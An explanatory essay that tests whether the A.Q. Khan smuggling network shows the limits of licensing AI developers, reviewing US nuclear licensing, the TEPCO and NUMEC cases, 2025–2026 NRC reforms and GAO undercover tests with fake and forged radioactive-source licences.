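# Civil Nuclear Licensing, the A.Q. Khan Network and the Limits of Licensing AI

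## The argument, and the four kinds of nuclear control it depends on

Under civil nuclear licensing, a party must get a government's permission before it builds or runs a reactor or a fuel plant, or holds nuclear material. The government can enforce the licence's conditions or withdraw the licence. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who took charge of Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme in 1976, later led a network of suppliers, middlemen and front companies that sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network never applied for a reactor or materials licence. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to license its developers, and their critics can cite the Khan case to argue that smugglers do not apply for licences.

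An American utility that wants a reactor must first apply for a licence. Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act (US Code, govinfo) bars anyone outside the government's own weapons work from possessing or using a "utilization or production facility", a category that includes power reactors, without a licence from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Enrichment plants need a licence too. Louisiana Energy Services, also known as Urenco USA, received one in 2006 for a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*, the agency first prepares an environmental study and a safety evaluation, an independent board holds a hearing, and no uranium gas may enter the plant until inspectors have checked the construction against the licence.

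Khan's network bought parts for the same kind of technology, centrifuges, in another way. In December 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman and Khan's chief lieutenant, signed a $13 million contract with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm, for 25,000 aluminium components. Deliveries began in December 2002 to front companies in Dubai, one of them called SMB Computers. SCOPE's representatives later maintained that they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records no application to a nuclear regulator anywhere in this chain. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted the German cargo ship BBC China, which was carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya.

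In a 2005 Naval Postgraduate School thesis that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised, Christopher Clary called the Khan affair the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. He wrote that supplier networks, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs had all ended up "outside of state oversight and control".

### The five steps

The argument from Khan to AI runs as follows.

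1. Nuclear licensing reliably governed the operators who sought licences.
2. Khan's network obtained and sold enrichment technology without passing through such licensing.
3. Export control and intelligence, not domestic licensing, stopped the network.
4. AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that made 1 to 3 true.
5. So an AI licence would bind those who comply, and would leave illicit diffusion (the spread of a technology by theft, smuggling or deception) to export control and intelligence.

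Steps 1 to 3 are historical claims, and each includes a word whose exact meaning matters. "Reliably" in step 1 has to cover applicants who lie as well as honest ones. Whether the network avoided licensing altogether depends partly on where its technology came from, since a design taken from a licensed plant was once inside the licensing system. "Stopped" could mean that governments exposed the network, seized a cargo or ended the sales for good. These events can happen years apart, and different agencies may deserve credit for each.

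The argument depends most on the comparison with AI in step 4. That comparison holds only if AI developers want legal standing enough to apply for a licence, as utilities do, if a small group can take the technology away and reproduce it elsewhere, and if export officials and intelligence services have something to watch for, as they did with centrifuge parts. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making adviser, examined the comparison in a 2023 essay for Asterisk. He found that both technologies have a choke point. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large clusters of computers, which outsiders can locate and observe. He also found that the analogy fails in places. Inspectors know what safe reactor operation looks like and which nuclear activities lead towards weapons. For AI he saw no consensus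 on which activities are unsafe, and somebody who finds a computer cluster cannot easily tell whether its owner is using it for good or ill.

The conclusion is about how far licensing reaches, so a person could accept all five steps and still want an AI licence because they think the compliant companies are the ones most worth binding.

### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom, uranium-235 (U-235) and the slightly heavier uranium-238 (U-238). U-235 splits easily and releases energy, but it makes up less than 1% of the total. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5% U-235, and some new designs call for between 5 and 20%. Weapons use at least 90%, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

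Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. A conversion plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The gas then enters a cylinder spinning at high speed, where the heavier U-238 moves to the wall and the lighter U-235 collects near the centre. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them in a cascade, which sends the richer gas on to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas back to the one before. The US Department of Energy describes the cascade as the means of reaching whatever enrichment level the operator wants.

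Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. If the plant loses none of these, it must remove 825 atoms of U-238 to reach 4% enrichment, which leaves 175 atoms in all. Reaching 90% leaves about 8 atoms, which means removing about 167 more. By this count, more than four-fifths of the work is done once the uranium is suitable for a reactor. A real plant loses some U-235, and the effort needed to remove each atom varies, so the true fraction is lower, though still more than half.

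This is why FAS's *Gas Centrifuge Technology* treats the centrifuge as a dual-use machine, one with both civil and weapons uses. The World Nuclear Association holds that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed for it. That is a fair point about how an operator arranges centrifuges in a cascade, but it is less reassuring about the centrifuges themselves, which separate the same two kinds of atom for either use.

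A centrifuge is also an assembly of parts. The network sold two Pakistani models, the P-1 and the more advanced P-2, and Laufer puts the number of parts in the P-2 at around 100. A workshop that cuts aluminium tube for a centrifuge handles no uranium and runs no nuclear plant, so rules that apply to uranium or to plants do not obviously cover it.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks

Because enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material, governments had to decide what to require of countries that wanted it for fuel. Their main answer was the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose full text is available from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that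 definition, and every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. The other members promise not to receive or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. They also accept safeguards (accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article III.2 bars all members from providing a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, with no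 deadline. A member that judges its supreme interests to be in jeopardy may withdraw on three months' notice.

The treaty does not forbid members from enriching uranium. Robichaud points out that it allows such a wide range of peaceful uses that a state can meet all its obligations and still come close to having a weapon.

India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026), so Khan's own government had made none of these promises, while Iran and Libya had. The promises also bind only states, so a businessman in Dubai cannot breach the treaty itself, only the laws that the governments he deals with have passed to carry it out.

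The treaty's members meet every few years to review how it is working. The May 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022, but the treaty stays in force regardless. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the latest deadlock to Iran.

### Who is controlled, what is checked, who enforces

Four kinds of control appear in the argument or behind it, and people who draw lessons from nuclear history often run them together.

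| Control | Who comes under it | What officials look at | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic licensing | Companies and people who build, operate or possess something inside the country | Safety, security and peaceful purpose of a particular activity | The national regulator, with prosecutors for serious offences |
| Safeguards | States and, through them, their licensees | Whether nuclear material matches the accounts | The IAEA inspects and reports; governments apply pressure or sanctions |
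| Export control | Exporters, shippers and brokers | The goods, the buyer and the end use | Licensing agencies, customs and prosecutors |
| Intelligence | Anyone a service decides to watch | Contacts, purchases, payments and shipments | Police, customs, navies and diplomats who act on what the service finds |

Countries draw on international rules and models for their domestic licensing. Article 7 of the 1994 *Convention on Nuclear Safety* obliges each member to run a licensing system for nuclear installations and to prohibit operation without a licence. The IAEA's *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (Stoiber, Cherf and colleagues, 2010) contains model clauses for governments that are writing such laws. The clauses first prohibit any person from carrying out an activity unless the regulator has authorised or exempted it. They then set out the regulator's powers, which include sending inspectors into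 the premises at any time, ordering work to be suspended, imposing fines and revoking the licence.

The law forbids everyone in the country to act without a licence, but most of the regulator's instruments depend on it already knowing who and where the licensee is. An unlicensed operator commits an offence, but the regulator has no file on him and no inspection schedule for his site, so somebody has to find him first. A licence "binds the compliant" only in the sense that these instruments work on people who have come forward.

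Under nuclear safeguards, licensees measure and record the nuclear material they hold, the state keeps a national system of accounts, and IAEA inspectors verify the result. Robichaud explains that under a basic agreement, the state itself declares what it submits to inspection. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in the 1990s, when the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which states adopt voluntarily and which gives inspectors more information and access. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol.

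The IAEA long suspended most of its detailed safeguards measures for states with little or no nuclear material. Its board tightened this arrangement in 2005 after recognising it as a weak point. Safeguards are designed to track nuclear material, and a crate of centrifuge parts contains none, although the Additional Protocol does require states to report exports of certain listed equipment.

AI proposals have also borrowed from this model. OpenAI's founders wrote in a 2023 memo, which Robichaud quotes, that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The Khan argument is about licences, but the IAEA inspects what states have declared and does not license operators.

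Export control requires a licence before listed goods, software or know-how leave a country. Stoiber and colleagues divide it into a ban on unauthorised transfers, a list of what the ban covers, a procedure for deciding applications, checks that the buyer has not diverted the goods, and penalties. In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on Pakistani television, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to maintain such controls, including controls on goods in transit and on the financing of shipments.

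Unlike the other three controls, intelligence can target someone who has not applied for, declared or shipped anything. Its weakness is that a government watching someone must still decide whether to act. Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan in the early 1970s, soon after he started work at a Dutch centrifuge contractor. Laufer reports that American officials later persuaded the Dutch authorities twice not to arrest him so that the monitoring could continue.

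### Export control is licensing too

Step 3 of the argument contrasts export control with licensing, which is confused if taken literally, because nuclear exports are themselves licensed. The NRC's *§ 110.5 Licensing requirements* bars anyone from exporting listed nuclear equipment or material from the United States without a general or specific licence. A general licence covers a whole class of exports and needs no application, while the commission issues a specific licence to a named person after approving an application (FindLaw, *§ 10.110.19 Types of licenses*, 2025). Exporters of some other items, such as maraging steel, a very strong alloy used to make centrifuges, go to the Department of Commerce instead, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 10.110.1 Purpose and scope*. Like a reactor licence, a specific export licence has a named holder, gives permission in advance and carries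 conditions. Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act covers both in one sentence, which requires a licence to "possess, use, import, or export" a facility.

If a form of licensing helped to catch the smugglers, the Khan case cannot show that all licensing is powerless against them. The argument has to be about domestic licences, which govern who may build, operate or possess something within a country. For AI, the equivalent is permission to develop or run a powerful model at home. A permit to ship advanced AI chips abroad is a form of export control, which step 5 separates from domestic licensing.

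## How a licence binds the operator of a reactor or fuel plant

The Khan argument begins with the claim that nuclear licensing reliably governed the operators who sought licences. The United States is a good place to test that claim because the NRC publishes its procedures and the government has declassified much of the file on the most serious suspected failure, at a uranium plant in Pennsylvania.

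### Getting the licence

The NRC's main rules for reactors are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Nearly all American power reactors went through Part 50's two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the applicant first submits a safety analysis report containing the design, site data, and an account of possible accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then compare the design with the regulations. They also review the geology, the weather, the nearby population, the emergency plans, and whether the applicant has the technical skill to run a plant. An independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, does its own review and reports to the commission. Before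 the NRC can issue a construction permit, a three-member licensing board must hold a public hearing, which members of the public can ask to join as full parties.

According to the NRC's guidance for applicants, the construction permit lets the company build the plant but not operate it. For the operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis report with the finished design and its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the case again, but this time the NRC holds a hearing only if somebody with an interest in the outcome requests one. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply under Part 52 for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation together. That licence lists the inspections and tests the plant has to pass, and the NRC must verify the results before the reactor can start.

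A plant that enriches uranium or makes reactor fuel usually needs a licence under Part 70, which covers "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The applicant must state how much material it wants, in what form, where it will keep it and how it will use it. It must also analyse what could go wrong, such as an accidental chain reaction, and submit plans for guarding and measuring the material.

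The NRC gets most of its information from the applicant. According to its backgrounder, the safety review of a standard reactor design is based primarily on what the applicant submits. This works well enough if the applicant is honest, and it explains why so much of the system deals with what happens after the licence is issued.

### Keeping the licence

An operating licence contains technical specifications, which set limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure and list the equipment that must be working. If the reactor goes outside a limit, the operator must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at operating power plants. Under Part 50, the plant must give them offices and the same access as its employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

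Operators also have to report on themselves. They must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of certain less serious events. Anyone licensed to hold special nuclear material must report a loss or theft within an hour of discovering it. Giving the NRC false or incomplete information is itself a violation.

The NRC can fine a licensee more than $300,000 per day for violations. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act also lets it revoke a licence, including for a false statement in the original application. Even without revocation, a shutdown order can cost a licensee a great deal of money. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it did not let the plant restart for about two years.

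Licensees pay for most of this supervision. In its fee rule for 2026, the NRC put its budget at $971.5 million, of which it must recover about $819 million in fees. It bills most applicants $337 for each hour of staff time.

### Why operators comply

A power reactor cannot move, and its location is public. The owner has usually spent billions of dollars before selling any electricity (the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion) and can recover that money only by running the plant for decades. If the owner loses the licence, the plant stops earning money, but somebody still has to pay to guard and dismantle it.

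The operator also depends on other companies that check its licence. Under Part 70, a fuel supplier must verify before shipping that the customer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material, though a forged licence might defeat that check. The Price-Anderson Act requires power-reactor licensees to carry liability insurance and in return limits what they can owe after an accident. Control-room staff also hold individual NRC licences, which they can lose.

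These are strong reasons to get and keep a licence, but weaker reasons to be truthful, because an operator that would lose so much from a shutdown also has a reason to hide a defect that might cause one.

### Accounting for the material

Inspectors can check a pump by looking at it. It is harder to check uranium powder or plutonium solution, because a thief could take a little at a time, and some material always ends up in pipes, filters and waste. Fuel plants therefore keep accounts in much the same way as a shop keeps track of its stock. At set intervals they measure everything on the site and compare the result with their books:

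Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts an accounting period with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg. It should have 550 kg left, but it measures 547 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a 3 kg gap is worrying depends on how precisely the plant measures. The four figures all come from weighing and sampling, so each has an error. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.2% of each figure, the errors are about 1.0, 2.4, 2.3 and 1.1 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 3.6 kg. Even with no material missing, the plant would then find a gap of at least 3 kg, in one direction or the other, about four times in ten. If the plant measures four times more precisely, the combined error falls to 0.9 kg, and chance alone would produce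 such a gap only about once in a thousand periods, so 3 kg would warrant an investigation.

The method works less well in very large plants. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium. A big reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 0.2% error on that is 16 kg, or two significant quantities.

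If 16 kg is one standard deviation and the inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time, a thief would have to take about 53 kg before they had a 95% chance of detecting the theft.

Taking stock every month would make a sudden theft of 8 kg stand out, because the error on a month's 667 kg is only about 1.3 kg. A theft of 700 grams a month would still be hard to detect, and a scale that reads slightly wrong will be wrong in the same direction every month. Plants and the IAEA therefore also use cameras, seals and guards, which do not depend on these measurements.

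### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

"Reliably governed" could mean that licensees obey every rule, that a regulator can find and correct those that do not, or that licensed companies do not supply weapons programmes. People who cite the success of nuclear licensing rarely say which they mean.

Licensees do not always obey the rules. On 29 August 2002 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had falsified inspection reports and concealed this for years. Many of the cases concerned cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, in the campaign group publication Nuke Info Tokyo, puts the number of affected reactors at 13 of TEPCO's 17. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems counted 29 suspect cases at eight reactors. The lower number may reflect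 the agency's warning, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*, that up to eight reactors might still be running with cracks. The agency saw no immediate danger in the cracks.

TEPCO published its own findings on individual cases. In one, signs of cracks appeared in the English version of an inspection report but not in the Japanese version, and the company did not tell the ministry in charge. In another, the company reported the serious cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water from the steam, but gave a false date for their discovery. It also had no record of the underwater welding that had repaired three cracks in the dryer's central ring.

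The regulator learned of the concealment through an employee of General Electric, which had carried out inspections for TEPCO. The employee reported it to the Japanese government in mid-2000, two years before the public heard of it. Sources cited in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* said that the regulator could not confirm the allegations at first because TEPCO had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. The regulator was in effect relying on the company under suspicion to gather the evidence. According to a chronology that TEPCO compiled, the regulator suggested that TEPCO write to General Electric for information about the dryer. General Electric replied that the man who had run the job had since left.

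The agency also admitted later that it had seen streaky patterns during inspections in 2001 but had not recognised them as cracks, The Japan Times reported in *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003). By then, inspections had found cracks at reactors belonging to two other utilities.

After the case became public, TEPCO's president and several other executives resigned, and the company agreed to take five reactors out of service for inspection. All 17 of its reactors were shut for a time in 2003, according to a Los Angeles Times article reposted by TokyoProgressive. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 more falsifications at its nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002, made to pass compulsory government inspections. The three-year limit for prosecution had passed, so the company would probably escape punishment, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at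 N-plants*.

I would not call that reliable detection, but the government could correct TEPCO once it knew, because the reactors were still in place and the company badly wanted to run them again.

### The uranium missing from Apollo

NUMEC, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, made reactor fuel at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some of it was for the US Navy, whose reactors run on highly enriched uranium. The government owned that uranium and leased it to the company. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, took an inventory at the plant and found a large shortage.

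Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* collects the declassified documents. By early 1966 the commission had established that 178 kg of U-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. It could attribute some of this to known processing losses, but could not explain 93.8 kg, nearly four times the IAEA's later significant quantity. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put the cumulative loss at about 260 kg by the end of 1966. That was only 1.2% of what the plant had received, but enough for several bombs. When a later owner was closing the plant, the NRC expected 337 kg to remain unaccounted for. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium, but maintained that further processing losses could explain it.

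Officials knew by February 1966 that the accounting system might not reveal a deliberate diversion. Minutes of a briefing that month record that the system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility". The commission charged companies for uranium they lost, which was a sensible way to discourage waste, but a company that wanted to pass uranium to someone else could pay the charge.

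Suspicion fell on Israel's nuclear weapons programme because NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had business and personal ties there. The early inquiries were not very thorough. The commission decided in 1966 that the loss did not warrant an FBI investigation. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should register as a foreign agent, they did not ask about the uranium. The CIA's director requested a new investigation in 1968, and the FBI ended it the next year. In 1976 the attorney general told President Ford that he could not rule out criminal charges, since the FBI had never properly investigated the loss. A wider investigation followed, but prosecutors never charged Shapiro, who denied that any uranium had been diverted and died in 2016.

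GAO tried again in 1978 but left the question open; the energy department and the NRC cooperated fully with its review, while the CIA and FBI did not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). The NRC meanwhile investigated whether one of its senior officials had given Congress his real view of the evidence, in an inquiry published by the National Security Archive as *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive*.

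The case for a diversion rests mainly on two pieces of evidence. A former employee told the FBI in 1980 that he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck one night in 1965, with a shipping document for Israel. The CIA also reportedly found traces of uranium near Israel's Dimona nuclear site enriched to 97.7%, a level the United States produced only at Portsmouth, Ohio, for naval fuel. If that report is correct, the uranium was American, but this alone does not show which plant it left from. The CIA has not released the underlying reports, and the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that investigators had acknowledged no meaningful link between the traces and NUMEC. Mattson rejects Hersh's account. He is not neutral, having written a book arguing that Israel obtained the uranium, but even he calls the evidence strong rather than incontrovertible.

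NUMEC therefore leaves the claim that licensees do not supply weapons programmes unproven. If the diversion happened, a licensed company supplied a foreign bomb programme and nobody took its licence away. If it did not happen, the accounts were too poor for the government to show that. (The theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco, the European enrichment company, is a separate problem, since accounts of uranium do not track drawings.)

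The record best supports the claim that regulators can find and correct licensees, though even this claim needs qualifying. Regulators can always find the company and the plant, but finding the violation may take an insider, as it did in Japan, or material accounts accurate enough to distinguish theft from waste. Step 1 can support the Khan argument in this limited form, but it does not show that everyone inside the licensing system was under control.

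### Faster licensing since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on the grounds that licensing has restricted the nuclear industry too tightly. The United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order requires the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC must also cap its fees, reduce its staff and finish rewriting its regulations by late November 2026.

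The NRC had already been working on one alternative to Parts 50 and 52. Part 53, which it approved in March 2026, is voluntary and gives calculated accident probabilities a much larger role in deciding what a plant must do (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). A separate proposal, Part 57, would create a fast route for very small reactors. To qualify, an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, 2026).

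The NRC published the main proposal on 1 July 2026 and called it its most comprehensive update to power plant licensing in decades. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes its 17 main provisions. Companies could start building parts of a plant that do not affect safety as soon as the NRC accepts their application for review. Licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20, and operators could make some changes to their safety methods without the NRC review now required. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version, about three months after the order's deadline.

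Other changes are further along. Fee caps took effect in August 2026, though the NRC left fixed decision deadlines for a later rule. In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors built under Department of Energy or military programmes. A November rule sets stricter timetables for contested hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that another rule would end the advisory committee's routine review of licence renewals from February 2027, unless the rule draws significant objections.

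Most of this affects how long and how closely the NRC examines an application, and a company still needs a licence to run a commercial reactor. But one proposal would remove the need for a Part 70 licence for pilot fuel plants that the Department of Energy has authorised for non-commercial work, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*. These plants would still need one before selling fuel commercially.

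Opponents of the test-data rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews and that the safety requirements had not changed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports both positions, as well as NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell's warning to Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". It is too early to know whether the faster reviews will miss more problems. In 2001, Japanese inspectors saw streaks but did not recognise them as signs of cracks, which suggests that the loss of experienced staff could matter at least as much as the new deadlines.

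## What happens when the applicant is fictitious or the licence is forged

TEPCO and NUMEC were real companies, so their regulators knew where to find them. Somebody who wants radioactive material for an attack could invent a company instead. Licensing can still hinder them, because they have to buy the material from a licensed seller. Like a reactor-fuel supplier, an American seller of other radioactive material must check before shipping that the buyer's licence covers the order. This check can stop a buyer who never meant to follow the rules, provided the seller carries it out and it is reliable.

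The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that had looked into NUMEC, tried to get past this system with fake companies in three undercover operations. It published the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

### Five categories of source

The tests concerned sealed sources, which are small amounts of radioactive material inside a capsule. Builders use them in gauges that measure soil density, hospitals use them to treat cancer, and oil companies lower them into wells to study the rock. The IAEA ranks them in five categories based on the smallest amount of each substance that could permanently injure someone who handled it. The table applies these categories to americium-241, a common material in gauges. A curie is a unit of radioactivity.

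| Category | Multiple of the smallest injurious amount | Americium-241, in curies | How the seller must check the buyer's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | 1,620 or more | With the regulator or its online system |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 1,620 | With the regulator or its online system |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 1.62 to 16.2 | A copy of the licence is enough |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | Less than 1.62 | A copy of the licence is enough |

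An attacker could put such material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. A dirty bomb causes no nuclear explosion, and nobody could make a nuclear weapon from the sources in GAO's tests. The NRC expects that most dirty bombs would release too little radiation to kill anyone. The cleanup could still be very expensive. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a 2019 accident at the University of Washington involving about one curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 amount, cost $156 million.

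### A licence in 28 days

In autumn 2006 GAO's investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. The following February they applied for licences to own moisture-density gauges, one from the NRC and one from Maryland. Maryland is one of the "agreement states", which license most radioactive materials themselves under an agreement with the NRC. There were 34 then, and there are 40 now.

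An NRC examiner rang nine days later to explain what was wrong with the form and to ask for a promise that the company would return its gauges to the office before moving them to a new site. The investigators sent the promise, although the company had no office. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Dirty Bomb Vulnerabilities* (2007) records that the licence took 28 days and went to a drop-box at a UPS shop. Nobody from the NRC had visited. The examiner had a list of 12 suggested checks, such as searching for the company online, but could skip them if nothing looked suspicious. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told the Senate that even a web search or a call to a local government office would have raised serious doubts.

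The licence allowed four or five gauges. The investigators removed this limit from a copy of the licence and faxed the copy to two suppliers, who both agreed to sell. One offered twice as many gauges as they had asked for, at a volume discount. A supplier's representative later explained that his firm checked the order against the faxed copy and did not confirm the terms with the NRC.

Accounts differ on what happened next. PBS (2007) reported that GAO ordered 45 gauges and cancelled before delivery, and the Senate staff described purchase contracts. Kutz and colleagues testified that GAO bought nothing, and they gave no number of gauges. The suppliers had given GAO price quotes and commitments to ship. The figure of 45 is still plausible, because McGaffigan (2007), in *NRC Licensing of Sealed Radioactive Sources*, told the Senate on the NRC's behalf that the bids covered more than ten times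 the americium the licence allowed, enough to reach the bottom of category 3.

GAO withdrew its Maryland application after the examiner said she would inspect the office before granting a licence. The planned inspection stopped the fraud even though the state had not detected it. Such checks also delay honest applicants, and Maryland expected the whole process to take about seven months.

The NRC stopped issuing new materials licences for about two weeks, then began requiring a visit or a meeting with each new applicant. McGaffigan, one of its commissioners, admitted that the agency had "missed the vulnerabilities". In a statement, the NRC (2007) also argued that the danger was small, comparing the radiation from the bomb GAO could have built to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. The Senate staff noticed that an applicant with no premises could still satisfy the new procedure by attending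 a meeting at the NRC's own offices.

### Three visits in 2015

By the time of the second operation, regulators were visiting applicants they did not know, so GAO rented empty premises for three new fake companies. One company applied to the NRC and two applied to agreement states, each for a single 16-curie source of the kind used in oil wells, just below the category 2 threshold. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) notes that the investigators did not try to make the premises look like a working business.

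The NRC and one of the states visited in May 2015 and refused to issue a licence. In August a reviewer from the other state visited, accepted the company's assurances and handed over the licence before leaving.

GAO ordered one source with this genuine licence. It then changed the manufacturer and model number on a copy of the licence and ordered a second source from another seller. Both sellers quoted a price and were ready to deliver. Together the two sources would have held 32 curies, about twice the category 2 threshold, although the genuine licence allowed only one category 3 source. GAO again stopped before buying anything, and neither seller shipped a source.

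The NRC pointed out in its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* that all three regulators had used essentially the same guidance. The state that granted the licence found in its own inquiry that its reviewer had not followed all the procedures, while the staff who did follow them had refused. This is a good defence of the guidance, but the NRC's stated reasons for the refusals were inadequate safety facilities and incomplete applications, not a suspicion that the companies were fake. A group with more money could have equipped the building and hired someone who knew how to complete the application.

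The NRC also wrote to the agreement states, telling them to stop assuming that applicants were acting in good faith. In 2019 it tightened its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

### Forged licences in 2021 and 2022

For the third operation, GAO forged licences instead of applying for one. Starting in 2020, it set up five shell companies in four states and made the licences from images it found on the internet. Regulators did not know about the companies, so they did not visit them.

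Two American sellers accepted the forgeries. GAO paid them, and each shipped a category 3 source, one in late 2021 and the other in early 2022. An investigator inspected each shipment at the pickup point and refused it, and the source was returned to the seller. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO succeeded in ordering the sources "but did not receive" them. That is accurate, since the shipper or seller kept control throughout, but nothing in the licensing system had stopped either delivery.

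The other attempt, an import, failed because the foreign seller asked the state named on the licence whether it was genuine. The state recognised the forgery and contacted the FBI, which traced the order to GAO. American rules did not require the seller to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers of those quantities must verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through its online system. The NRC concluded that GAO agreed these controls were effective, but GAO said only that the stricter check exists and did not test it. GAO did show that someone might avoid the check and still get a category 2 quantity by buying category 3 sources from several sellers. The NRC's National Source Tracking System records who holds each category 1 and 2 source but does not cover category 3, so nobody would add up the purchases.

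### The rule that failed on a tied vote

In 2016 GAO recommended that sellers of category 3 sources confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator. NRC staff advised against this in 2017, but in December 2021 the commissioners told them to draft a rule requiring it.

The staff finished the draft a year later. Under NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, a seller would have had to use the online system or contact the authority that issued the licence. The second option was needed because 30 of the 39 agreement states kept their category 3 licences out of that system in 2022. Applicants would also have had to show, for instance by installing safety equipment, that they would use the material as they claimed.

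Such a check would have exposed every forged or altered licence in GAO's three operations. It would probably have missed the first order in 2015, when GAO used a real licence that a state had issued to a fake company.

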